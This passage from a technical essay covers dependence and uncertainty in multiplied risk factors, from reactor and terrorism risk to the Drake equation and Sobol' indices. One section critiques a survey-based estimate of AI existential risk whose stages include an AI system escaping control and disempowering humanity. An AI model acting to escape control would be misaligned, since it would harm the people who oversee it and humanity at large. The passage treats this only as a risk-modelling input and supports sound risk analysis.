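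For two steps with the same lognormal rate, the correct answer is exp(σ²) times the answer obtained by assuming independence. This factor is 1.6 if the analyst knows the rate to within a factor of 3, 2.6 for a factor of 5 and 7.1 for a factor of 10, so the correction is largest for rates with the least evidence. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, calls this kind of dependence "state-of-knowledge correlation" and covers it in guidance on uncertainty in reactor risk assessment.

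Shared uncertainty has the opposite effect on alternative routes. It lowers the chance that at least one works, because a second route adds less when it is likely to fail for the same reason as the first. If either of the two steps, each with a 1% or 19% chance of working, is enough for the attack, the chance that at least one works is 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.0181 = 18.2%, compared with 19% under independence.

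A shared unknown can also link factors that measure different things. If the experts who estimated the number of actors, the attempts and the success rate all relied on the same survey of cybercrime, a flaw in that survey would distort all three estimates. Each expert's range might be reasonable, and a reader could not detect the link from the ranges alone.

### Common causes

The events themselves can also be dependent, whatever the analyst knows. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from floods that disable both, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands, or 100 times as often. Floods then cause most of the joint failures, so making each pump more reliable in dry conditions would hardly reduce the risk.

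Ferson and colleagues list fire, vibration, contamination and a shared manufacturing history among the common causes of failure, and note that in engineering practice such failures can often dominate random hardware failures. Earthquakes are another standard case because they shake every component in a plant at once. A report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the joint failure of components in earthquakes concentrates on those for which how dependence is treated makes an important difference to the results. This is a sensible way to limit the work, because analysts rarely have the data to model every pair of components.

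In a misuse model, attacker skill is a common cause of success at every step. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of four steps 80% of the time, while the rest pass each step 20% of the time. Each step then has an overall success rate of 50%, and multiplying the four rates gives 6.25%. But the skilled half complete the attack 41% of the time and the rest 0.16% of the time, so the average is 20.6%. More research into the separate rates would not correct the 6.25% estimate, because those rates are already exactly right.

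The remedy is to calculate the product separately for each skill group and then average the results, because the steps may be close to independent among attackers of equal skill. This requires an estimate of how many attackers are skilled, which may itself be very uncertain, but it replaces a vague question about correlation with one that an expert can understand.

Skill can also link whole factors. Suppose two of the 10 actors in the running example are skilled groups that each make 6 attempts a year with a 4% success rate, and the other eight are unskilled groups that each make 1 attempt a year with a 0.25% success rate. The average actor makes 2 attempts, and the average success rate per actor is 1%, so multiplying these averages by 10 actors gives 0.2 successes a year. The true figure is 12 × 4% + 8 × 0.25% = 0.5 successes. At $50 million per success, expected harm is $25 million a year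 rather than $10 million. The formula still works if the expert averages the success rate over attempts, which gives 2.5%, but an expert who pictures a typical criminal group will probably average over actors instead.

A new tool that makes an attack easier may also lead more people to attempt one. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of actors and the probability of success separately in their model, which can leave out that link.

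### Adversaries who choose

Floods do not look for the weakest levee, but attackers do look for weak targets. Several methods for protecting American infrastructure against terrorism use the formula

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. The running example has the same structure, with N × A in place of the threat. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that the formula is a poor guide to spending on defence. It does not adjust for correlations among its three components, and the risks it gives for separate targets do not add up properly. The scores also do not tell a defender how best to divide a budget, and the three inputs are subjective and ambiguous. Behind these complaints is a more basic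 one, that analysts assign probabilities to an intelligent opponent's actions when they should be modelling how that opponent pursues a goal.

An invented example shows how a correlation can reverse a ranking. One depot has a guard on duty half the time. An attack on it would succeed 20% of the time with the guard there and 80% without, or 50% on average. A second depot has no guard but a better fence, and an attack on it would succeed 60% of the time. Each faces a 10% chance of attack per year and a loss of $100 million if an attack succeeds. Multiplying the chance of attack, the average chance of success and the loss gives an annual risk of $5 million for the first depot and $6 million for the second. But if attackers watch the first depot and strike only when the guard is away, its true risk is $8 million, which is higher than the second depot's.

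The formula gives the right result if vulnerability is the probability of success given that an attack occurs, which here is 80% rather than 50%. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) says that analysts could in theory estimate conditional distributions and multiply them. Its committee considered threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable way to break down risk, and found the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes near the state of the art. But the committee called the product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It said analysts could not represent feedback so simply, because a choice that affects one factor changes the others.

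The committee also quoted a 1976 warning by Rasmussen, who had directed the *Reactor Safety Study*. That study assumed that failures are basically random, and Rasmussen wrote that this assumption is surely not valid for deliberate human action. Feedback can also occur without deliberate attacks. The committee's table on flood risk includes the possibility that better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a levee fails.

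Ezell and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the product as a useful first-order indicator. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, for natural hazards as much as for terrorism. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the words "given that it occurs" hide the attacker's reason for attacking. For example, an attacker might wait for a day when the chance of success is above some minimum. If that chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100% on a given day, an attacker with a minimum of 50% attacks on half of all days and succeeds 75% of the time, while a more patient one with a minimum of 90% attacks on a tenth of days and succeeds 95% of the time. An analyst who does not know how patient the attackers are should therefore treat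 the number of attempts and the success rate as negatively dependent.

Brown and Cox also give an example in which the attacker does research before choosing. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and a success would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 whichever plan is used. On present knowledge the attacker will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker first finds out for certain whether B would work, and uses A if it wouldn't. The probability of an attack by plan B is now 60%, and so is the prior probability that B would work. Multiplying them gives 36%, but the true chance of a successful attack by plan B is 60%, because the attacker uses B only when it is sure to work.

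Their figures give the following expected deaths. In the last column, the attacker can research both plans, and uses A if it would work and B only if A would fail.

| Defence | No research | Research on B only | Research on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Concentrate on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Divide between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

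Concentrating the defence on B is best only if the attacker cannot do useful research. Dividing the defence leads to 60,000 more expected deaths in that case but fewer in the other two. When the attacker's information is unknown, Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the smallest maximum expected loss, which here is the divided one.

However, their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans does not follow. They reason that only then might no attack take place. Full research does lower the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%, but every attack then succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. In the table, full research lowers the expected loss only for a defender who concentrates on A, the worst choice in every column. The threat figure alone is misleading because vulnerability rises as threat falls.

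Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that the alternative methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right that a small example disproves the claim that the formula always ranks targets correctly. But it does not show how often real rankings are wrong or by how much, and neither side tested this.

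Cox's alternative is a two-level model. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence with the best result. The model represents feedback directly, but it requires the defender to know what the attacker wants and what the attacker can find out. If the defender is wrong about either, the predicted response may be wrong too.

Sometimes the analysis itself changes the risk it estimates. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they will probably fail, and carries out the third. No correlation coefficient can correct that estimate, because publishing a revised ranking would change the attacker's choice again.

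### Substitution between targets

Attackers who can switch between targets also create negative dependence between factors. Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year, all against banks or all against clinics. An attempt on a bank has a 0.5% chance of success and would do $100 million in damage if it succeeded, while one on a clinic has a 2% chance and would do $25 million. Expected harm is $10 million a year in both cases. An analyst who thinks the two cases are equally likely would estimate a mean success rate of 1.25% and mean damage of $62.5 million. Multiplying these by 20 attempts gives $15.6 million a year, which is too high because the targets with more to lose are harder to break into. The negative covariance between success rate and damage accounts for the $5.6 million difference.

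The numbers of attempts on banks and on clinics are also negatively dependent, because the attackers can make at most 20 attempts in total. Either number could be as high as 20, but adding the two upper limits would give an impossible total of 40.

Substitution matters most when an analyst estimates the benefit of a safeguard. If attackers are targeting banks and the banks halve the attackers' success rate, a model with fixed factors predicts that harm will fall from $10 million to $5 million. But if the attackers move to clinics, harm stays at $10 million. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) allowed for this a year before Cox's critique by letting attackers' preferences shift in response to spending on security. An analyst can therefore still multiply the factors as the final step, provided they recalculate the threat for each defence.

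### When the dependence is unknown

Often an analyst has reasonable estimates of the separate probabilities but no idea how the events are related. The separate probabilities still limit the answer. If events A₁ to Aₙ have probabilities a₁ to aₙ, the chance that all of them happen satisfies

max(0, a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(a₁, …, aₙ)

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician who proved in 1935 that no narrower ones are possible without information about how the events depend on each other. The upper bound holds because the events cannot all happen together more often than the rarest of them. The lower bound holds because the chance that at least one event fails to happen is at most the sum of the separate chances of failure, (1 − a₁) + … + (1 − aₙ). Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the bound.

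Four attack steps that each have a 50% chance of success therefore all succeed with a probability between 0 and 0.5. The probability is 0.5 if the same half of attackers pass every step, and it is 0 if, for example, nobody who passes the first step can pass the second. Independence gives 0.0625, and the mixture of skilled and unskilled attackers gives 0.206.

If one of several events is enough, the bounds are

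max(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, a₁ + … + aₙ)

If an attacker has two alternative routes that each work 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is between 30% and 60%. For rare events, these bounds are proportionally much closer together than those for a chain, where every step must succeed. Ferson and colleagues give an example of two events with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002. The chance that at least one happens must be between 0.002 and 0.003. The chance that both happen can be anything from 0 to 0.001, and the upper limit is 500 times the value under independence.

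Bounds also exist for whole distributions, and those for the mean of H are simple. When factors are always positive, the mean of their product is largest under perfect positive dependence, in which they all reach every percentile together. For the running example that mean is about $21 billion, or $20 billion if the success rate cannot exceed 100%. The smallest possible mean is $10 million, because the average of ln H is ln 10,000,000 under any dependence, and the average of eˣ is never less than e raised to the average of x.

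Under perfect positive dependence, the 95th percentile of H is the all-pessimistic figure of $6.25 billion. The correlation formula gives the same result, since the log standard deviation is 4 × 0.978 = 3.91 when ρ = 1. The mean is more than three times this percentile because the worst 5% of possibilities account for almost all of it.

A dependence other than perfect dependence can push the 95th percentile above $6.25 billion. Perfect dependence makes the extreme values occur together, which makes a few outcomes enormous, but a percentile depends only on how many outcomes pass a given level, not on how far they pass it. In the earlier example, four factors each have a 4% chance of being 100 times their median and otherwise equal it. Under perfect dependence, all four are high together 4% of the time and H is $10 million the other 96%, so its 95th percentile is $10 million. If no two factors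 are ever high at once, one of them is high 16% of the time, and the 95th percentile is $1 billion.

The same thing can happen with the lognormal factors. Matching the worst 5% of values for the number of actors with the worst 5% for attempts per actor, in order, gives a total of at least 500 attempts a year throughout that 5%. Matching them in reverse, so that the most extreme number of actors goes with the least extreme number of attempts per actor, raises that minimum to 926, although it also lowers the highest totals. Matching the success rate and the damage in the same way, within the same 5% of cases, puts H above $21 billion in all of them.

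### Are the bounds too wide?

A range of $10 million to $21 billion for expected harm looks useless, and the usual objection to such bounds is that they include forms of dependence that nobody believes in. The reversed matching above, for example, requires actors and attempts to reach their worst 5% together but move in opposite directions within it, and no plausible account of criminals would produce that pattern. An analyst who reports only the full bounds ignores useful knowledge about which forms of dependence are plausible.

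The objection is a good reason to add knowledge, but not to assume independence, which is a strong claim about the world, though an easy one to make. Often the analyst knows the sign of the dependence. Ferson and colleagues suggest that analysts could reasonably assume that components with similar manufacturing and repair histories are either independent or positively dependent. They also describe a case of negative dependence. If one of two backup systems always starts first, it wears more, so the two are less likely to fail together.

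If passing one of the four attack steps never makes passing the next less likely, each conditional probability is at least 50%, and the lower bound rises from 0 to 0.0625. Independence is then the most optimistic assumption a defender could make. In the running example, ruling out negative dependence raises the lowest possible mean from $10 million to $68 million. If the analyst also accepts joint normality and believes that every log correlation lies between 0 and 0.3, the mean lies between $68 million and $380 million. That range is still wide, but the analyst can defend it and can also simulate correlations between 0 and 0.3.

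Some useful bounds don't depend on how the steps are related. If one necessary step has a 1% chance of success, the whole attack has at most a 1% chance, however skilled the attacker is at everything else. A defender can therefore set this bound with good evidence about one hard step.

The bounds are also narrow when all the probabilities are high. Murray and colleagues note that attempts to quantify safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe, often make problematic independence assumptions. If a safety case rests on four claims that each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 81% under independence and between 80% and 95% under any form of dependence. Independence is therefore close to the most cautious assumption for this argument, but for the four 50% attack steps it gives only one eighth of the highest possible risk.

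## Carrying joint uncertainty through the model

An analyst can calculate the distribution of a product of lognormal factors by hand, even when their logarithms are correlated. Few real models have this form. If the chance of success has a beta distribution, or if attacks succeed more often once defenders are overloaded, there is usually no exact formula. Analysts then typically use Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the distribution from a large number of random trials.

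### The procedure

For the running example, the steps are:

1. Choose a distribution for each factor. Here each is lognormal, with the stated median and a log standard deviation of 0.978.
2. Decide how the factors depend on each other. Independence is also a decision, and the analyst should state it.
3. Draw a value for every factor. The computer picks a random percentile for each one and looks up the value there. Percentiles of 62, 31, 88 and 47 give 13.5 actors, 1.2 attempts each, a 3.2% success rate and $46 million in damage.
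4. Put the values into the model. This draw gives harm of $24 million.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, perhaps 10,000 times, and keep every result.
6. Average the results to estimate the mean, and sort them to find the percentiles. With 10,000 results, the 500th from the bottom and the 500th from the top mark the 90% interval. The share of results above $100 million estimates the chance of exceeding that threshold.
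7. Run the simulation again with new random numbers. If the answers differ by enough to matter, use more draws.

### Why the mean converges slowly

The standard error of a simulated mean measures how far it typically lies from the true mean. It equals the output's standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent draws. For a lognormal output with log variance v, the standard deviation is √(eᵛ − 1) times the mean. In the running example, v is 3.83, so the standard deviation is 6.7 times the mean. The standard error is therefore 21% of the mean with 1,000 draws and 7% with 10,000. If every pair of factors has a log correlation of 0.3, v rises to 7.28 and the standard error with 10,000 draws is 38% of the mean. Reducing the standard error to 5% would take about 18,000 draws with independent factors and 580,000 with correlated ones.

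The error is large because a few extreme values account for much of the mean. With independent factors, half of expected harm comes from the 2.5% of cases in which harm exceeds $460 million. With correlations of 0.3, half comes from the 0.35% of cases above $14 billion, and a run of 1,000 draws will contain only three or four of them. Most runs of that size underestimate the mean, and an occasional run greatly overestimates it. The standard deviation of the results is a poor warning of this error, because a run that misses the extreme values underestimates the standard deviation too.

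Simulated percentiles become reliable with far fewer draws than simulated means. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of the 95th percentile is about 4% in the independent case and 6% in the correlated one. An analyst should therefore calculate the mean exactly where possible. Where it isn't possible, importance sampling helps by drawing extreme values more often than their distribution calls for and giving each of those draws less weight in the average.

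### Latin hypercube sampling

Latin hypercube sampling spreads the draws more evenly than ordinary random sampling. For a run of 1,000, the analyst divides each factor's distribution into 1,000 slices of equal probability and draws one value from each slice. The analyst then shuffles each factor's list separately and reads across the lists to get 1,000 sets of inputs. Every run includes exactly one value from the top 0.1% of each distribution. Ordinary sampling would miss that slice for a given factor in 37% of runs.

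Latin hypercube sampling guarantees good coverage of each factor on its own, but not of their combinations. It almost eliminates the sampling error in the mean of ln H, which is a sum of separate effects. It reduces the error in the mean of H in dollars much less, because the separate effects of the four factors account for only 14% of the variance of H and the rest comes from combinations. In a large run, it cuts the squared error by roughly 14%, which lowers the standard error with 10,000 draws from 6.7% to 6.2%. Analysts who multiply very uncertain factors may therefore gain less from the method than its reputation for efficiency suggests.

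### Building in dependence

The most transparent way to link factors is to add their common cause to the model as a parent variable. The computer draws the parent first and then draws each factor given the parent's value. In the running example, the parent could be an unknown level of criminal threat, Z, that affects all four factors:

ln X = ln m + σ × (√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × E)

Here X is any of the factors, m is its median and σ is its log standard deviation. Each draw uses one value of Z for all four factors and a separate value of E for each. Z and E are standard normal, so the logarithms of any two factors have a correlation of ρ. With ρ = 0.3, moving Z to its 95th percentile multiplies the median of each factor by 2.4 and raises median harm from $10 million to $340 million. An expert with no opinion on whether the correlation is 0.3 may well be able to judge whether a bad surprise would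 multiply every factor by 2.4.

A Bayesian network extends this to many variables, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. In the earlier example, half the attackers pass each of four steps 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Each success makes it more likely that the attacker is skilled, so the conditional probabilities of the four steps are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%. Their product is 20.6%, the correct answer. The network does this updating automatically, whereas an expert who estimates the conditional probabilities directly must do it unaided.

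This approach requires a long questionnaire. An event with five possible causes, each present or absent, has 32 combinations of causes and needs a probability for each. Murray and colleagues, whose models are built around a Bayesian network, shorten the list with logic gates. An OR gate requires only the chance that each cause would produce the event alone. They also use a "choice" gate for an attacker who can take only one of several routes, perhaps because trying a second would risk exposure. If two independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, having to choose one lowers the attacker's overall chance from 51% to 30%. The team omits the usual "leak" term, which would account for unlisted causes.

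When experts believe that inputs move together but cannot name a cause, a copula can link the inputs through their percentiles while preserving each input's distribution. With a normal copula, the computer draws a set of correlated normal values, converts each to its percentile, and looks up the value at that percentile in the corresponding input's distribution. Murray and colleagues mention copulas for this purpose but leave them out of their cyber models for simplicity.

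The type of copula matters most in the tail. Under a normal copula with a correlation of 0.3, if one factor is above its 95th percentile, the probability that a second is above its own 95th percentile is 14%. At the 99.9th percentile, this probability drops to 1.5%. Under the t copula, another common type, with three degrees of freedom and the same correlation setting, this probability never falls far below 22%, however extreme the percentile. Experts rarely have the data to tell which copula is right, so an analyst who cares about disasters should try both.

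Iman and Conover's rank-reordering method works on samples the analyst has already drawn. The analyst generates a table of correlated scores and rearranges each input's column to match the rank order of the corresponding scores. Suppose three draws give 4, 30 and 11 actors with 5, 1 and 2 attempts each. Total attempts are 20, 30 and 22, an average of 24. Rearranging the second column to 1, 5 and 2, so that more attempts go with more actors, gives totals of 4, 150 and 22, an average of 59. Each column keeps the same values, so the method also preserves the even coverage of a Latin hypercube sample.

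| Method | What experts must supply, besides any separate distributions |
|---|---|
| Common parent | A distribution for the shared cause, and each factor's distribution given that cause |
| Bayesian network | The arrows, and a probability for each event under every combination of its causes |
| Copula | A correlation for each pair, and a type of copula |
| Rank reordering | A rank correlation for each pair |

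Correlations that experts estimate pair by pair may contradict each other. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and B and C do too, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Asking experts about a common parent of the variables avoids this problem, because any set of answers gives a consistent joint distribution.

### Separate loops for ignorance and chance

The procedure above gives a distribution for long-run average harm. Two-level simulation also gives a distribution for next year's losses. An outer loop draws values for the uncertain factors, as before. For each draw, an inner loop simulates many years, with a random number of successful attacks and random damage from each. For this, the experts must also estimate how widely damage varies from one attack to the next.

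If the medians in the running example are right, there is an 18% chance of at least one successful attack in a year. Across the outer loop, this chance has a 90% interval from 1% to 96% and averages 30%. A single loop that drew the factors and then one random year would also give 30%, but you could not tell from it whether experts know the chance to be 30% or have hardly any idea what it is. An insurer setting next year's premium may need only the 30%, but a regulator deciding whether to pay for more research also needs the spread.

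Two-level simulation can be slow because 1,000 outer draws with 1,000 years each require a million simulated years. A formula can sometimes replace the inner loop. If successes occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is approximately 1 − exp(−N × A × p), so the analyst needs only the outer loop to get the figures above.

### The shape of the tail

The beta and PERT distributions that Murray and colleagues use have fixed limits, unlike the lognormal. They adjust both limits of a PERT distribution until it matches the expert's interval, so the limits can lie outside that interval.

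However, no PERT distribution can be as skewed as the factors in the running example. The most skewed PERT distribution for a positive quantity has its minimum and mode at zero, and its 95th percentile is only 3.5 times its median, compared with 5 times for the lognormal factors. If damage per success followed this PERT distribution with a median of $50 million, it could never exceed $386 million. The lognormal distribution exceeds that value in 1.8% of cases, which account for 13% of mean damage.

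The lognormal can go wrong in the other direction. Suppose experts know damage only to within a factor of 100 either way. A lognormal with a median of $50 million then has a mean of $2.5 billion, and half of that mean comes from values above $127 billion. If the targets are small businesses, no single attack could do that much damage, so the analyst should cut the distribution off at a defensible limit. Otherwise the expected value depends mainly on cases that cannot happen.

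### When the distributions are unknown

Ferson, who led the Sandia report on dependence, has long argued that Monte Carlo simulation cannot make up for missing knowledge about the distributions. The simulation requires a complete distribution for every input, so an analyst who knows only an input's range has to invent the rest.

Suppose experts can say only that each factor in the running example lies between one fifth and five times its best guess. One analyst makes every value in that range equally likely, and another does the same on a log scale. With independent factors, the first gets expected harm of $457 million and the second gets $49 million, though both would say they had assumed nothing beyond the range.

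A probability box, or p-box, avoids this by using two cumulative curves instead of one. The curves give the lowest and highest probabilities that harm is at or below each level, given what the analyst knows. If the analyst knows the ranges and medians of the four factors and that the factors are independent, the chance that harm exceeds $100 million lies between 0 and 69%, and expected harm lies between $1.3 million and $810 million. Without independence, the analyst can use the Fréchet bounds, which give a wider box.

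Such a wide box is little help in making a decision, and experts who supply only a range usually know more than that. They may be confident, for example, that values near the ends are less likely than values near the middle. A p-box is more useful as a check on a simulation. Trying five distributions may reveal that a result is fragile, but it can't prove that a sixth wouldn't overturn the result, whereas a bound can.

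### Pooling experts

When several experts estimate every step, the analyst must decide how to combine their estimates. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.1 for each of two steps and another gives 0.5 for each. Sampling one expert and using their estimates for both steps gives either 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. Sampling an expert separately for each step makes the estimates independent, so the mean is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the covariance between the estimates for the two steps, which arises because the same expert gives the higher probability for both.

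Murray and colleagues sample one expert at a time, with every expert equally likely. This is the better default, because experts who disagree about one step often disagree for a reason that also affects the other steps, such as a different view of how competent criminals are. Mixing experts step by step assumes that whoever is right about the first step is no more likely to be right about the second. That assumption may be reasonable when each expert specializes in one step, and mixing is unavoidable when nobody has estimated every step.

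Sampling one expert at a time still misses errors that all the experts share, such as those from a flawed survey. If the simulation treats an expert's ranges as independent within a draw, it also misses errors shared across that expert's answers.

### The Drake equation

A well-known argument about extraterrestrial life depends on the difference between multiplying best guesses and calculating a full distribution. It concerns the Fermi paradox: the vast number of stars suggests that other civilisations should exist, which seems to conflict with the absence of any sign of them. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors: the rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per such star, the fraction of those planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop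 intelligence, the fraction of intelligent civilisations that are detectable, and how long they remain detectable.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from using best guesses for these factors. Their toy example has nine factors that multiply to give the probability of intelligent life arising at a star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a probability of one in a billion, or 100 expected civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance that such a galaxy is empty would be e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they drew the nine factors at random instead, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

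The average number of civilisations is still 100, because the factors are independent and the midpoints are their means. But the median is only about 9, and the expected number is below 1 in about a quarter of draws. Crowded galaxies in the other draws raise the average without making empty ones less likely, so a best guess of 100 is a poor guide to the chance of finding none.

Sandberg and colleagues built the distribution for the real equation in two ways. They first collected published estimates of each factor and recombined them at random, then repeated the exercise with ranges they chose themselves. Most of these ranges were wide but conventional, such as 100 to 10 billion years for how long a civilisation stays detectable. But for the rate at which life begins on a habitable planet, they used a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

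| Estimated number of civilisations in the galaxy | Published estimates, recombined | The team's own ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that it is below 1 (probably alone in the galaxy) | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that it is below 10⁻¹⁰ (probably alone in the observable universe) | 10% | 38% |

The team then updated the second distribution to account for the failure to detect other civilisations. Searches of nearby stars raised the 52% probability only to between 53% and 57%, but the absence of any interstellar settlement raised it to 99.6%. The update mostly changed the factor for life, by far the least certain of the seven. The estimated lifespan of civilisations changed little, so the team does not see the failure to detect anyone as strong evidence that humanity will soon die out.

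Critics have concentrated on the distribution for the origin of life. It has a median of one event per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, which gives roughly even odds of life on nearly every habitable planet or on almost none. There is a 42% chance that the rate is below one in ten billion. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge how much depends on this factor. With every other factor fixed at its most optimistic published value, they still find a 41% chance of being alone in the galaxy. One critic gave the factor for life the same kind of distribution as the other factors, with a range from the literature. The chance of being alone in the observable universe fell to 0.004%, but the chance of being alone in the galaxy stayed at about 50%. The more modest conclusion, that an empty galaxy should not surprise anyone, is therefore less sensitive to this choice than the claim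 about the universe, although the same critic's preferred ranges reduced the chance of an empty galaxy to 6%.

Another objection is that the fractions in the equation cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so widening their ranges mostly makes life look rarer. Discovering a new chemical route to life might then make life look rarer too, because its origin would seem more uncertain. This would be a mistake in setting the range rather than in propagating it. An extra route can only raise the chance that at least one works, so the analyst should add it with an OR gate. The asymmetry itself is real, because one very unlikely step in a chain is enough to make the whole outcome unlikely.

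The critic who reworked the ranges also traced six of the lowest published figures for life and intelligence behind the recombined estimates, and reported that four did not match their sources. Sandberg and colleagues treat the factors as uncorrelated in their main results. They tested two possible causes of correlation, life spreading between planets and sterilising gamma-ray bursts, and found modest effects. They also note that Häggström and Verendel showed that enough correlation can change conclusions about which step is the hard one.

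### The same method applied to AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates 2022, posted under the name Froolow) applied the first of these methods to existential risk from AI. Its model, adapted from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, had six stages, running from strong incentives to build advanced AI systems, through the difficulty of making them safe, to a system that escapes control and permanently disempowers humanity. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums interested in the subject, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. Each of 5,000 simulations took one randomly chosen respondent's answer for each stage and multiplied the six answers.

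More than half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates summarised the results with the geometric mean of the odds, which was 1.6%. Bates argued that people who multiply their best guesses overestimate the risk because one low number in a chain outweighs several high ones.

Someone who accepts the simulated distribution should use its arithmetic mean, about 9.6%, as the probability of catastrophe, not the headline 1.6%. The simulations give a 7.6% chance that the risk exceeds 35%, and those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7% to the overall probability, which is already more than 1.6%. The comparison with the Fermi paradox is misleading here. The average number of civilisations can be in the millions even when there is a good chance of none, but because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, the mean of the possible risks is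 the probability that it happens.

Sampling stage by stage also breaks any link between a respondent's answers. One reader of the essay imagined two equally credible people, one of whom gives 10% for all six stages and the other 99%. Drawing all six answers from one person at a time gives an average risk of 47%. Drawing each stage's answer separately gives 2.6%, because nearly every simulation includes at least one low answer. In reply, Bates reported that most of the correlations in the survey involved a single stage, and thought the others were too weak to overturn the result.

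Multiplying each survey respondent's own six answers and then averaging the products gives 17.3%, compared with 9.6% when answers are mixed across respondents, so mixing lowered the mean by almost half. Bates considered an error of that size tolerable when the risk is uncertain by an order of magnitude, but it is about as large as many of the disagreements that such a model would be used to settle. The respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk were also close to the products of their own answers, which is another reason to keep each person's answers together.

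The geometric mean is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each stage, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. After this change, the risk could still be much lower or higher than the average.

Other readers objected to the chain itself. A model in which six things must all go wrong leaves out any catastrophe that happens another way, and respondents who are reluctant to give very high probabilities lower the product at every stage. Bates tried merging some of the stages, which made very low risks less common but left the headline result largely unchanged. Neither merging stages nor drawing more samples from the remaining ones accounts for the catastrophes the model leaves out.

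## Measuring which inputs matter

Once an analyst has a joint distribution for the output, the next step is to divide the output's uncertainty among the inputs. The most common measures are Sobol' indices, which divide up the output's variance. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' introduced them in the early 1990s.

### First-order and total-effect indices

The first-order index of an input is the share of output variance that the analyst expects to vanish if that input alone became known. For an output Y and an input Xᵢ, it is

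Sᵢ = Var(E(Y given Xᵢ)) / Var(Y)

To find the numerator, the analyst holds Xᵢ at one value, averages Y over all the other inputs, repeats this for every possible value of Xᵢ, and takes the variance of the averages. The total variance is the numerator plus the average variance that remains once Xᵢ is known, so the numerator is also the expected reduction in variance from learning Xᵢ.

The total-effect index is the share of output variance that the analyst expects to remain if every input except one became known:

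Tᵢ = E(Var(Y given all inputs except Xᵢ)) / Var(Y)

With independent inputs, Tᵢ equals Sᵢ plus the variance from every interaction that involves Xᵢ. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, distinguish the uses of the two indices. The analyst uses the first-order index to find the input for which learning the true value would reduce the variance most, and the total-effect index to find inputs that can be fixed anywhere in their ranges with little effect on the output.

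The standard way to estimate both indices uses paired samples. The analyst draws two independent samples, A and B, each with N sets of inputs. For each input, the analyst makes a hybrid sample by copying A and replacing that input's values with those from B. Each run from A differs from the matching hybrid run in only that input, and half the average squared difference between their outputs estimates the numerator of Tᵢ. Each run from B shares only that input with the matching hybrid run, and the covariance of their outputs estimates the numerator of Sᵢ.

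With k inputs, this takes N × (k + 2) runs. For four inputs and a sample size N of 10,000, that is 60,000 runs, which a computer can do almost instantly for a simple product. A simulation that took an hour per run would need nearly seven years. For slow models, analysts often fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, and calculate the indices from that. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) does this with 1,000 runs of the original model.

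An analyst who has already run a Monte Carlo simulation can use it to estimate first-order indices and make a first ranking of the inputs, without running a second, specially designed simulation. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of models that value flexible investments, describes methods that work from the inputs and outputs of an existing simulation. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) covers estimators based on ranks. These sort the runs by one input, so that neighbouring runs have almost the same value of that input and can be used as ready-made pairs.

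### Formulas for a product

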